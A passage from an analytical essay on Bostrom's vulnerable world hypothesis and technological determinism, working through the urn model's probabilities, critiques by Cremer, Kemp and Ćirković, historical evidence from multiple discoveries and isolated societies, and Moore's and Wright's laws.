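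The thought experiment shows that a disastrous technology is conceivable and that good intentions might not contain it, but it is not evidence that such a technology exists. Bostrom gave his imaginary bomb nearly every property that makes control difficult, including common materials, a simple recipe and no defence. Few real weapons combine all of these. The real candidate he takes most seriously is biotechnology, where a published result might one day let people with basic training cause mass deaths.

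### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features.

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that nearly everybody opposes.
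2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when they see their vital security interests at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom's threshold for "devastation" is fairly low. He counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. No twentieth-century war or epidemic killed close to 15 per cent of the world's population, but humanity could recover from an event of this size, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the result is an existential catastrophe, but sets it aside. A reader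 who accepts the ordinary version needs further reasons to accept the stricter one.

This definition makes the colour of a ball depend partly on the society that draws it. A technology that would ruin a semi-anarchic world might be only grey in a better governed one. Easy nukes are a policing problem because the danger comes from individuals and small groups, but Bostrom also describes black balls that pose different dangers and need different remedies.

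| Bostrom's example | How the devastation happens | What might prevent it, in his view |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and a few of them want to | Extremely effective policing in every state |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states gain by attacking before their rivals do | Effective global governance |
| Worse global warming | Very many people each do slight damage for their own benefit | Effective global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
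| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into another form of matter | More caution before the experiment |

He considers the last example extremely improbable, but he worries more that the calculations behind such reassurances can be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield about 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Neither better policing nor global governance would help against this kind of error, because well-coordinated people acting in good faith would also go ahead.

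Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody has good reason to be confident that it is false.

### How the odds build up

The urn can be turned into a calculation. Suppose that each draw has a 0.1 per cent chance of being black. By the same reasoning as for the arrival rate, with draws in place of years, the chance of at least one black ball in *n* draws is

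P(*n*) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance is 9.5 per cent after 100 draws, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 99.3 per cent after 5,000. If people take a risk that looks negligible each time, the harm becomes almost certain after enough repetitions.

These figures assume that the urn contains black balls. If there is a 50 per cent chance that it contains none, every figure falls by half, and the total can never exceed 50 per cent, however many balls people draw. The model therefore combines uncertainty about whether nature permits a given shortcut to mass destruction, which no policy can change, with uncertainty about when people would find it, which depends on how fast they draw and where in the urn they reach.

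Harmless draws are also evidence about what the urn contains. Someone might start out thinking it equally likely that the urn has no black balls or that each draw has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing one. That person should become less worried as harmless draws accumulate.

| Number of draws | Chance of a black ball, if each draw has a 0.1% chance | Chance of a black ball, if there is a 50% chance that the urn holds none | Chance that the urn holds black balls, if all draws so far were harmless |
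|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 32% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 49.7% | 0.7% |

Bostrom's remark that people have "just been lucky" is hard to reconcile with the last column. If history contains thousands of independent draws with the same odds, the better explanation is that black balls are absent or much rarer than one in a thousand. Bostrom could reply that nobody would be alive to count the draws if one had killed everyone, so survival is weak evidence about extinction. But his own threshold is a disaster that kills 15 per cent of humanity, which would leave plenty of historians. A stronger reply is that past inventions are a poor sample of future ones, because medieval craftsmen could not reach the parts of the urn where engineered viruses might lie. If the chance per draw has risen in recent decades, centuries of safe inventions are weak evidence that the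 next one will be safe. Nobody knows the chance per draw, and the calculation can't determine it.

### What Bostrom says about giving up technology

Before turning to policing and government, Bostrom considers whether humanity could avoid drawing a black ball by halting technological development. He calls technological relinquishment "exceedingly unpromising" in this general form. By technology he means every useful technique, including scientific ideas and ways of organizing people, so a complete halt would require inventive activity to stop almost everywhere. He doubts that anyone could achieve this, and it would cause permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe.

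He does support narrow restraint. He argues that people should not work on biological weapons or on ways of altering the climate that a single person could use. They should also avoid laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that might let a country make bomb material with less energy or in a smaller plant. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that risk. Ideally, he writes, technology in this area would go backwards, making uranium harder to enrich. His general principle is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones come first.

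Bostrom says that this principle is compatible with plausible forms of determinism. Even if people were bound to develop every technology they could, the date would still matter, because society might be more capable or have better defences if the technology arrived later. He uses the same point against researchers who defend dangerous work by saying that somebody else would do it anyway. If their work made no difference to the date of the discovery, it would waste time and money, so they should stop. If it brought the discovery forward, even by a month, they would bear some responsibility for that month.

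This reply points out a real inconsistency in the researcher's position, but it rests on the assumption that the only benefit of research is an earlier discovery. Research that doesn't change the date of a discovery can still be worthwhile to a researcher who expects to handle the discovery more safely than a rival would, or who wants the patent or the prize. Whether greater safety is a good enough reason depends on how much control the discoverer has over what happens next, and the discoverer of easy nukes would have hardly any.

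Restraint can also fail to last. If destruction keeps its advantage over defence even after both are fully developed, delay does not solve the problem. Changing people's motives helps only a little against easy nukes. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people today, would be willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter. He estimates that halving this group would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, since nobody knows how many willing people it would take. Suppose the number needed is between one and a million, with each of the six tenfold intervals in that range equally likely. Halving the group then changes the outcome only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one, which covers about 0.3 of one tenfold interval, or 5 per cent of the range.

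He therefore turns to prevention on a very large scale. His most extreme example is a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. He estimates that this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output if the price fell to about 140 dollars per person per year. He admits that such a system could entrench a despot. He does not judge whether anyone should build it overall, and claims only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason in its favour.

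The strength of that reason depends on how well narrow restraint works. If governments could prevent the most dangerous research, they would have less need to watch everyone afterwards. A ban would still require inspectors who could find forbidden laboratories, but watching laboratories is much less intrusive than watching the whole population. Bostrom proposes several measures of this kind, such as background checks on staff in certain laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He presents them as partial protection against particular black balls, and he is right that they would not stop a weapon made from household materials.

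### From arrival to futility

The claim that people will eventually obtain a dangerous capability does not by itself show that nothing can prevent the disaster. The argument from the first claim to the second has the following steps.

1. Technological development continues.
2. If it continues, people eventually obtain every important basic capability.
3. An easy way to devastate civilization is one of these capabilities.
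4. People therefore eventually obtain an easy way to devastate civilization.
5. Trying to prevent the devastation is therefore futile.

The first four steps form a valid argument, though Bostrom presents the completion of all capabilities only as a conjecture and the existence of a black ball as a hypothesis. The conclusion about futility also requires the premise that once a capability is certain to arrive, no choice about its date, its form, who holds it or what defences exist can change the chance of devastation. Without that premise, the argument shows only that people can't keep the capability out of the world for ever while research continues. "Prevention" can mean either keeping a weapon from existing or keeping it from destroying a civilization.

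Bostrom rejects the missing premise. He states that his hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed. Under its "unless" clause, people could possess the dangerous capability and survive if the world left the semi-anarchic condition in time.

Nuclear weapons are the nearest real test of whether choices made after a dangerous technology arrives can affect what it does. The first were built in 1945, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb four years later. When Bostrom wrote, only nine states had nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties and other efforts to limit their spread, and nobody had used one in war since Nagasaki. This suggests that such choices can matter, but it is only one history, and the two superpowers together held about 70,000 warheads at the peak. Bostrom cites one estimate that the chance of avoiding nuclear war was below 50 per cent, and also scholars such as Kenneth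 Waltz who think the danger was always very low. If the pessimists are right, luck may have mattered more than good policy, though policy could still have affected the odds.

A fatalist could defend the missing premise by arguing that if a dangerous capability exists forever and carries some minimum risk each year, disaster becomes certain in the long run, whatever the precautions. The mathematics is correct, as it is for the urn. But the argument makes a strong assumption, that no future society could reduce the risk below that minimum, and neither the completion conjecture nor the vulnerable world hypothesis provides evidence for it.

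### The charge of determinism

Bostrom's critics object more to what he and others leave out than to fatalism. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach to existential risk, which locates humanity's potential in advanced technology. They include Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord in this approach. They argue that scholars who take it often treat hazards as the product of "inevitable and near-autonomous technological progress" and seldom ask who creates those hazards or why. As evidence, they cite the completion conjecture, Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism, and a belief among effective altruists (people who try to do good in the most cost-effective way) that controlling technology is too difficult to be worth the effort. The three ideas are distinct, but in Cremer and Kemp's view they have the same result, that scholars rarely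 treat stopping a technology as a serious option.

The approach's usual alternative is to slow some technologies and speed up others. Cremer and Kemp ask why this should be easier than an outright ban. Technologies are connected, so slowing one and speeding up another around the world would take finely tuned regulation, and regulators would have to know years in advance which unbuilt technologies were dangerous. It is a good question, but part of the difficulty applies to bans too, because a government that wants to ban only dangerous research also has to know which research is dangerous. If one country refuses to join, however, a ban can fail completely, whereas a partial slowdown still gains some time.

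They are less convincing when they cite *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* as work that considers halting dangerous technology "outright impossible". Bostrom is that pessimistic only about ending invention in general. In the same passage he supports forgoing particularly dangerous lines of research and names several. He also wrote in 2009 that one need not accept any strong form of determinism to see technology as a major influence on human life. Judging by the published evidence, he is a determinist about whether most capabilities eventually arrive, but not about when they arrive, in what order or to what effect.

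Cremer and Kemp also can't tell whether the determinism they see is descriptive, a belief that people cannot stop technology, or prescriptive, a belief that they should not. They point to an inconsistency in how scholars of existential risk treat different technologies. These scholars were often willing to stop dangerous biological research, such as experiments that make viruses more transmissible or deadly. But Ord's recommendations on artificial intelligence, which he considered the largest risk of the century, favoured research into making it safe over delaying it. Cremer and Kemp suspect the difference arises because advanced AI is central to the future these scholars want and enhanced viruses are not.

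An alternative explanation is that many companies and governments expect to profit from artificial intelligence, whereas hardly anyone makes money from more dangerous viruses, so a ban on the virus research would meet much less resistance. Cremer and Kemp write that they have yet to see a convincing argument that bans are more feasible in biology, but this one at least deserves an answer. Both explanations could be true of the same person, but they have different implications. Evidence that a ban would work should change the mind of someone who thinks bans are impracticable, but not of someone who wants the technology.

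Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe gives the suspicion some support because it includes permanent stagnation, and Cremer and Kemp quote him on this point in the book-chapter version of *Democratising Risk*. A person who accepts that definition has a reason to reject a general halt even if it were easy. That reason concerns what makes a future good, not whether technology is inevitable. It does not count against a ban on one weapon, which would leave most technology untouched.

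Cremer and Kemp think determinism also distorts how scholars study risk. Analysts of natural disasters usually study the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are and how they respond. Cremer and Kemp argue that existential risk scholars concentrate on the hazard, perhaps because reducing exposure to a technology seems pointless once its arrival looks inevitable. They may be right about this focus on hazards, but their explanation is doubtful. Engineers strengthen buildings because nobody can prevent earthquakes. Someone who thought a dangerous technology was bound to come would likewise have more reason to study exposure and vulnerability. Bostrom's three features are also an account of vulnerability, although a very general one.

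Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification as evidence that technology can be controlled, though technical failure may have mattered as much as the law in that field. They add two historical arguments against the idea that competition dictates what people build. People used glass and steam engines for ceremonies for centuries before they put them to practical use. Early factory owners chose coal-fired steam engines over more reliable and efficient water mills because steam let them build in towns, where there were plenty of desperate workers. These examples show that people can have a capability long before they find an application for it, and that owners' interests can decide which of two technologies wins. Neither example involves a strategically powerful technology that people understood, could build and permanently gave up, which would be much stronger evidence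 against the completion conjecture.

### The complaint about randomness

Cremer and Kemp think the argument makes technological progress too inevitable, but in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković makes what looks like the opposite complaint, that the urn makes it too random. In his reading, Bostrom treats invention as essentially a matter of chance, within limits set by physics and by what is available at the time. All three features of the semi-anarchic condition then concern what people do after a dangerous ball appears. Ćirković would rather find the black balls while they are still in the urn and leave them there, and he proposes a map of possible technologies for this purpose.

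He compares Bostrom's pessimism about relinquishment to his own despair when his car breaks down. A car has tens of thousands of parts, and repairing it "in its general form" looks hopeless to someone who doesn't understand them. But a good mechanic knows roughly what each group of parts does and which ones usually fail, so the owner doesn't need to replace the whole car or monitor every part.

The comparison is partly unfair, since Bostrom also wants to single out the dangerous parts and rejects only the general version. It is also weak because a mechanic has seen thousands of broken cars, but nobody has seen a civilization break down from its own inventions. Ćirković also says that the phrase "technology policy" appears just once in the paper, although Bostrom's first policy recommendation opens with it. Still, Ćirković is right that Bostrom spends far more of the paper on policing and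 governance than on directing research.

An urn can be both random, as Ćirković complains, and certain to produce a black ball, as Cremer and Kemp complain. Suppose it holds 1,000 balls, one of them black, and people draw at random without putting any back. Nobody can predict the next ball, but the black one must come out by the 1,000th draw. The chance that it has appeared is 10 per cent after 100 draws, 50 per cent after 500 and 100 per cent after 1,000. If every draw instead had a constant 0.1 per cent chance of producing a black ball, those figures would be 9.5, 39 and 63 per cent. The first version is closer to Bostrom's urn, because he stipulates that no ball goes back.

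Both complaints concern parts of the model in which human choice plays no role. The balls are drawn in random order and the urn always empties in the end, so the process is hard to predict in the short run and impossible to steer at any time. Making the draws less random would not answer Cremer and Kemp, because the urn would still empty, and Ćirković's complaint would remain even if the urn might never empty, because luck would still determine the next ball.

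It is an assumption that someone will eventually draw the black ball. New inventions make further inventions possible, so people may add balls to the urn as they draw. Suppose the urn starts with 1,000 balls and the number within reach grows by 1 per cent with every draw. The black ball then becomes an ever smaller share of the total, and the chance that anyone ever draws it is only about 10 per cent. Drawing faster doesn't change this chance, because the urn grows with each draw, not each year. The completion conjecture amounts to the claim that the urn of important capabilities does not grow like this. That may be true if the important capabilities are few and people go looking for them, as governments do with weapons. It is harder to defend for the vast number of things people might invent.

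Bostrom recognizes that his urn is too simple and suggests several changes. The balls could have textures that give a clue to their colour. Elastic bands could join some of them, so that pulling one out drags others along. The urn could be a long tube, in which some balls have to come out before others are within reach. Many people could be grabbing for balls in pursuit of wealth and fame, instead of one careful hand drawing them.

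Texture lets people choose which balls to draw. Suppose the urn holds 1,000 balls, one of them black, and people draw ten a year. If they draw blindly, the black ball comes out after about 50 years on average. If they can recognize it by touch and leave it until last, it comes out after 100 years. The urn takes 100 years to empty in both cases. But many people are drawing, and any one of them who ignores texture, or likes how the black ball feels, can take it out at any time.

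## Evidence from independent invention and isolated societies

If a researcher recognises a dangerous ball in Bostrom's urn and leaves it there, the benefit depends on how soon somebody else would find it. The best historical evidence comes from independent multiples, which are inventions or discoveries made by two or more people without knowledge of one another. Heilbroner mentioned them only briefly, but other scholars have spent a century counting them and arguing about how to interpret the counts.

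### Lists of multiples

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known list of independent inventions and discoveries in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They searched histories of science and technology and found 148 cases, including calculus, sunspots, photography and the steamboat. They named two people in 90 cases, three in 36, and between four and nine in the other 22. They counted discoveries together with inventions, although inventions can vary more, since engineers who want to cross a river can build different boats while astronomers who look at the Sun will all find the same spots.

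Ogburn and Thomas argued that invention requires able people and a stock of existing knowledge and devices, and that because ability varies little from one generation to the next, the stock must explain most of the difference between periods. Once the parts of an invention exist, somebody is likely to combine them. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2004), in *Creativity in Science*, quotes the anthropologist Leslie White's blunter remark on how little intelligence it takes to put an engine in a boat: "An ape can do this." Ogburn (1923), in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, likened the growth of the stock to compound interest, because a larger stock makes new inventions more frequent.

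Some of Ogburn and Thomas's entries are doubtful. They listed nine claimants for the telescope, with dates from 1558 to 1609. One is Galileo, who wrote that he built his telescope after hearing about a Dutch one.

By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had listed 264 multiple discoveries, and in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) he wrote that the history of science contains thousands. In his view, a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Contrary to the usual view, he considered multiple discoveries normal and discoveries made only once "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

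Merton's claim is weaker than it sounds, because governments and funders partly decide which problems get attention. Someone could accept the claim in full and still think that a country can delay a discovery by not funding the search for it.

Some of his best evidence comes from Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many of his results unpublished. Cavendish measured how electric force weakens with distance in the early 1770s, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. By 1781 Cavendish had also found that current is proportional to voltage, which Georg Ohm published in 1827. This is about as close as history comes to an experiment in which a discoverer is removed. Other scientists still made both discoveries, the first about 12 years later and the second 46 years later.

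Merton explained discoveries made by one person as multiples that were cut short when someone published first. Scientists hurry to publish because they expect a rival to get there first, and the rivals stop once the result is out. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among the more plausible arguments for Merton's view, and it must be true in many cases. But it also makes the theory difficult to test, because even a discovery made by only one person doesn't count against it.

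### Whether the inventors made the same thing

Merton wrote mostly about science, but the law professor Mark Lemley made a similar case for technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He reviewed the histories of famous inventions, including Edison's light bulb, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and Watt's steam engine, and drew on surveys of hundreds of others. He concluded that two or more teams had independently invented almost every one of them at nearly the same time.

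The legal blog Written Description (2011) mentions penicillin and the photocopier as exceptions that Lemley discussed. He thought that true singletons often result from an accident or experimental error. But accidental discoveries can also happen more than once. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by chance in 1895, but two men in Philadelphia had accidentally made an X-ray photograph in 1890 without understanding what it was.

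In *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (IPWatchdog, 2011), John Howells and Ron Katznelson say that Lemley got the facts wrong about Edison, the Wrights, Watt and Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. In *Lemley Responds* (2011), Lemley stood by his thesis and complained that their paper was full of personal attacks.

Much of the disagreement about Edison is over what counts as the same invention. Several people had made electric lamps before him, mostly with thick pieces of carbon that had a low resistance and needed a large current. Edison used a thin filament with a high resistance. A lamp with 100 times the resistance gives the same power with a tenth of the current, which cuts the energy lost in the same wires to a hundredth. This made it affordable to light a district from a central power station. Far fewer people invented a lamp that was cheap to supply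 than invented an electric lamp of any kind.

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in 1966 that the Ogburn and Thomas list often treats a whole class of inventions as one invention. In 1787, for example, James Rumsey drove a boat with a jet of water that a steam engine pumped out of the stern, while John Fitch used steam to move rows of oars. IPBiz's *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) objects to Lemley's review on the same grounds. The telephone is another example. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray on 14 February 1876, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts, but Gray filed only a caveat, a notice that he was still working on a device and meant to patent it.

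Schmookler's objection barely weakens claims about capability, since Rumsey and Fitch both moved boats by steam. But it is a serious problem for the argument that multiples show a technology had to take the form it did. Differences in form can also affect how dangerous a technology is, as they did with nuclear reactors.

### What chance would produce

A long list of multiples can also arise when invention is largely a matter of luck. In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price asked his readers to imagine 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for an apple at random. Some apples will have one hand on them, some will have several, and some will have none.

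Suppose that each possible invention has an average of μ finders, who work independently of each other. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability that it has exactly *k* finders:

P(*k*) = μᵏ exp(−μ)/*k*!

If μ is 1, about 37 per cent of the possible inventions have no finder, 37 per cent have one and 26 per cent have more than one. Multiples then make up 42 per cent of the inventions people make, even though more than a third of the possible inventions are never made. For small groups of finders, the prediction is close to Merton's list. Out of 1,000 possible inventions, the formula predicts 184 with two finders, 61 with three and 15 with four, and Merton's list has 179, 51 and 17.

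Simonton reports in *Select Publication Abstracts* that a Poisson distribution predicts almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. He concluded that technical progress is largely indeterminate, because the same distribution implies a large proportion of total failures. He thought this much luck counted equally against the theory that progress depends on great geniuses. In 1979 he tested the theories again on 579 multiples and found the most support for chance, with Merton's explanation second.

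The formula fits worse for discoveries with many finders. It predicts fewer than one case with six or more finders, but Merton's list has eleven. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found that some discoveries had far more finders than a Poisson distribution predicts in Merton's list, a larger list of 1,434 multiples compiled by Simonton, a database of protein structures and a set of highly cited papers. This would happen if people look much harder for some discoveries than for others, or if some are much easier to make.

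A model can allow for this by giving each possible invention its own expected number of finders, with low numbers common and high ones rare (an exponential distribution). Both versions fit Simonton's 579 multiples well.

| Number of finders | Simonton's list | If every invention has the same odds | If the odds vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Four | 18 | 18 | 23 |
| Three | 104 | 105 | 101 |
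| Two | 449 | 452 | 449 |
| One | not listed | about 1,300 | about 2,000 |
| None | nobody can know | about 1,850 | about 9,000 |

The two versions predict similar numbers of multiples but very different numbers of inventions that were never made. The missing share of possible inventions is half if every invention has the same odds, and more than three quarters if the odds vary. No list of multiples can settle which version is right, because nobody can list the inventions that were never made. The lists are also incomplete. Simonton thought that they leave out many cases with only two or three inventors, which are easier to overlook.

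Li and his co-authors nevertheless conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. Their data cannot show this, since all four datasets contain only discoveries that people actually made. One of their leading examples is also weak. They treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, but Watson and Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data.

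Simonton's conclusion goes too far in the other direction. The failures he refers to are failures within a certain period, and μ grows as people keep looking, just as the accumulated arrival rate does. If people search for twice as long at the same intensity, μ rises from 1 to 2 and the share of inventions missed falls from 37 to 14 per cent. By the time μ reaches 5, that share is below 1 per cent. The misses are therefore good evidence that the timing of an invention depends on luck, but not that it would never have come.

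### How often researchers duplicate each other

A list of famous multiples can't show how common multiples are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy gathered studies of whole fields. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being beaten during a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database before publication, 2.9 per cent of the proteins were worked out independently by more than one team.

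The figure for patents is far lower. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever invented something first, and the patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02 per cent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications. This figure is probably too low, since many inventors who learn they have lost a race never apply. INSEAD Knowledge also points out that science lets several teams share credit for a discovery, while patent law does not.

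Clancy uses these rates to estimate how likely somebody else is to publish an idea that a researcher has given up on. If the chance is 2 to 3 per cent a year, it is 33 to 46 per cent over 20 years. But promising ideas attract more people. The most popular group of proteins in the database received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. If the chance for an important idea is 10 per cent a year, a figure Clancy uses only as an illustration, it is 88 per cent over 20 years.

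Clancy concludes that if the original discoverers had not made the major discoveries, someone else probably would have, but that this is not true of minor ones. This explains why Merton found so many independent discoveries among famous findings when they are rare among ordinary ones. Clancy thinks the discoveries least likely to have been made by someone else are those that turn out to be unexpectedly important, because few people were looking for them.

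Newer methods search millions of papers automatically, but people still need to check the results. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, used citation patterns to find 18,417 papers that might be simultaneous discoveries. They examined 80 and judged 64 to be simultaneous, but only 34 of those were independent. Their definition also covers authors who spread one discovery over two papers. They also found a flaw in the index that Li and his co-authors rely on, which scores a paper by whether later authors cite it without citing its sources. If one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the citing paper's score can drop from the highest possible value to the lowest.

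### Scientists on opposite sides

Independent discovery is easier to study when people cannot read each other's work. The First World War delayed scientific journals from enemy countries by more than a year, and the share of citations to enemy papers fell by 85 per cent. Clancy describes a study which found that the titles of scientific papers from the two sides became less alike each year until the war ended. Some of this divergence may have arisen because the war gave each side different problems to solve, but the scientists did not simply go on making the same discoveries in parallel.

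The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. When the Soviet Union opened up, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and checking how many had an American counterpart, which would be a much better test than anecdotes.

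### The Americas and Eurasia

The longest separation of large societies began when rising seas covered the land between Siberia and Alaska about 11,000 years ago. Apart from contact in the Arctic and a brief Norse visit, the two hemispheres then developed separately until 1492.

| Technology | Eurasia | The Americas before 1492 |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Wheat and barley in western Asia by about 8500 BCE | Squash in Mexico by about 8000 BCE, then maize; potatoes in the Andes |
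| Writing | Mesopotamia by about 3200 BCE; China later | Mexico and Central America by about 300 BCE, perhaps much earlier; knotted-string records in the Andes |
| Wheels | Carts by about 3500 BCE | Small wheeled clay animals in Mexico, but no carts |
| Iron | Widespread smelting after about 1200 BCE | No smelting; Arctic peoples hammered iron from meteorites |

Farming and writing are strong evidence of convergence. People in the Americas and the Old World domesticated different plants, and the scribes of Mexico had no contact with those of Mesopotamia. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) also includes the wheel among the technologies that separate civilizations developed, but the American evidence counts against this example as much as for it. Mexican potters understood that wheels roll, yet nobody there seems to have built a cart.

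The usual explanation for the lack of carts in Mexico is that there were no horses or oxen to pull them. That is a good reason to do without large carts, but porters carried heavy loads on their backs and could have used wheelbarrows. The wheelbarrow was also slow to spread in Europe. The Chinese had it by about the second century CE, but it became common in Europe only around 1200, thousands of years after the first European carts. People can therefore go a very long time without building a useful device even when they have all its parts.

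The order of inventions also differed between regions. In western Asia, people smelted copper well over a thousand years before anyone wrote. In Mexico and Central America, people had writing for many centuries before metalworking arrived, probably from South America, in about 600 CE. The Inca ran an empire of millions without any writing that scholars can read as language. Writing and metalworking don't depend on each other, so we would expect their order to vary if only logical prerequisites fix the order of inventions. This variation is difficult to reconcile with Heilbroner's single path.

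A determinist could answer that the Americas needed more time. In Mexico, permanent farming villages became common only around 2000 BCE, about 3,500 years before the Spanish arrived. Western Asia had such villages for longer than that before it had carts. Nobody can refute this answer, because the conquest ended the Americas' separate development. The comparison also has only two cases, and they were never fully independent, since the first Americans brought fire, stone tools and dogs from Asia.

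### Tasmania

Societies can also lose technologies. Tasmania became an island more than 10,000 years ago, and Aboriginal Tasmanians then lived apart from mainland Australia until Europeans arrived. Archaeologists have found that they once made bone tools and ate a lot of fish, but stopped doing both several thousand years ago. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that their population, which he estimated at about 4,000, was too small to maintain complicated skills.

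In his model everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most learners do worse than their teacher, by an amount α that is larger for difficult skills. Their results also vary by an amount β, so a few do better through luck or experiment. A larger population has more chances of such a success. If there are *N* learners, the change in skill from one generation to the next is on average

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

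Skill improves only if this is positive, which requires a population of more than exp(α/β − 0.577). That is about 80 people if α is 5 times β, about 600 if it is 7 times β, and about 4,500 if it is 9 times β. A population of 4,000 could keep the two easier skills but would slowly lose the hardest one.

Critics accept that the toolkit shrank but dispute the cause. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued in 2006 that simple tools suited people who moved often and had reliable food. Others have suggested that seals and shellfish gave more fat for less effort than fish did. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticized the model itself, arguing that people in small societies often learn from their parents rather than from the most skilled person, and that the evidence linking population size to complex technology is inconsistent. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had found such a link in 2010 among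 ten Pacific island societies, where larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools. Ten societies are too few to settle the matter, and it is hard to say how much of the change in Tasmania was a loss of skills rather than a choice.

Either way, Tasmania shows that a society can lose a capability. This qualifies Bostrom's remark that people can't un-invent a technology, but only slightly today, because modern weapon designs exist in many copies and billions of people share one network of knowledge. A skill that depends on a few hundred specialists may be easier to lose, particularly if much of it is unwritten practical experience.

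### If one inventor holds back

How long a scientist can delay a dangerous technology by keeping a discovery secret depends mainly on how many other people are looking for it. If someone else has a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, there is an even chance that silence will delay it by about 7 years or more. At 2.5 per cent a year, the figure is 27 years. A new weapon with obvious military value is probably closer to the first case.

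The evidence for determinism is strongest on whether people eventually gain a capability they know they want. It is much weaker on timing, which differed by decades between Cavendish and Ohm and by millennia between continents, and weakest on the form a technology takes. One inventor's refusal could greatly change the form even when it has little effect on timing, because the next person may build something quite different.

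Discoveries whose danger nobody foresees are a harder case. Few people are looking for them, so withholding one could delay its rediscovery for decades, but a scientist who doesn't recognise the danger has no reason to withhold it.

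## Evidence from measured trends and forecasts

Histories of invention record when somebody first made a thing, but many dangers depend more on when it becomes cheap enough for many people to own. Researchers can study falling prices in much more detail than first inventions, because they have decades of yearly prices for many products. Many of those prices fall along surprisingly regular curves, which can look like a sign that technology follows its own course.

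### Moore's law and Wright's law

In 1975 Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Researchers now also use the name "Moore's law" for the general claim that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after *t* years = starting cost × exp(−*gt*),

where *g* is the rate of decline. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule for aeroplanes in 1936. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles:

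cost = cost of the first unit × *Q*^(−*w*),

where *Q* is cumulative production. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20 per cent, *w* is 0.32. The usual explanation is that people get better at making something by making it.

Under Moore's law, progress depends only on the passage of time, which people don't control. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) therefore describes the law as treating progress as "inexorable". Under Wright's law, people can make a technology improve faster by producing more of it, and the improvement ends if they stop producing it.

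Suppose cumulative production of a device has doubled every three years, and its cost has fallen by 20 per cent with each doubling, or about 7 per cent a year. A law relating cost to cumulative production and a law relating cost to time both fit this record perfectly. Their predictions differ only if the growth rate of production changes.

| Cumulative production over the next 12 years | Cost under Moore's law (now = 100) | Cost under Wright's law (now = 100) |
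|---|---|---|
| Keeps doubling every three years | 41 | 41 |
| Doubles every 18 months | 41 | 17 |
| Stops growing, because nobody makes any more | 41 | 100 |

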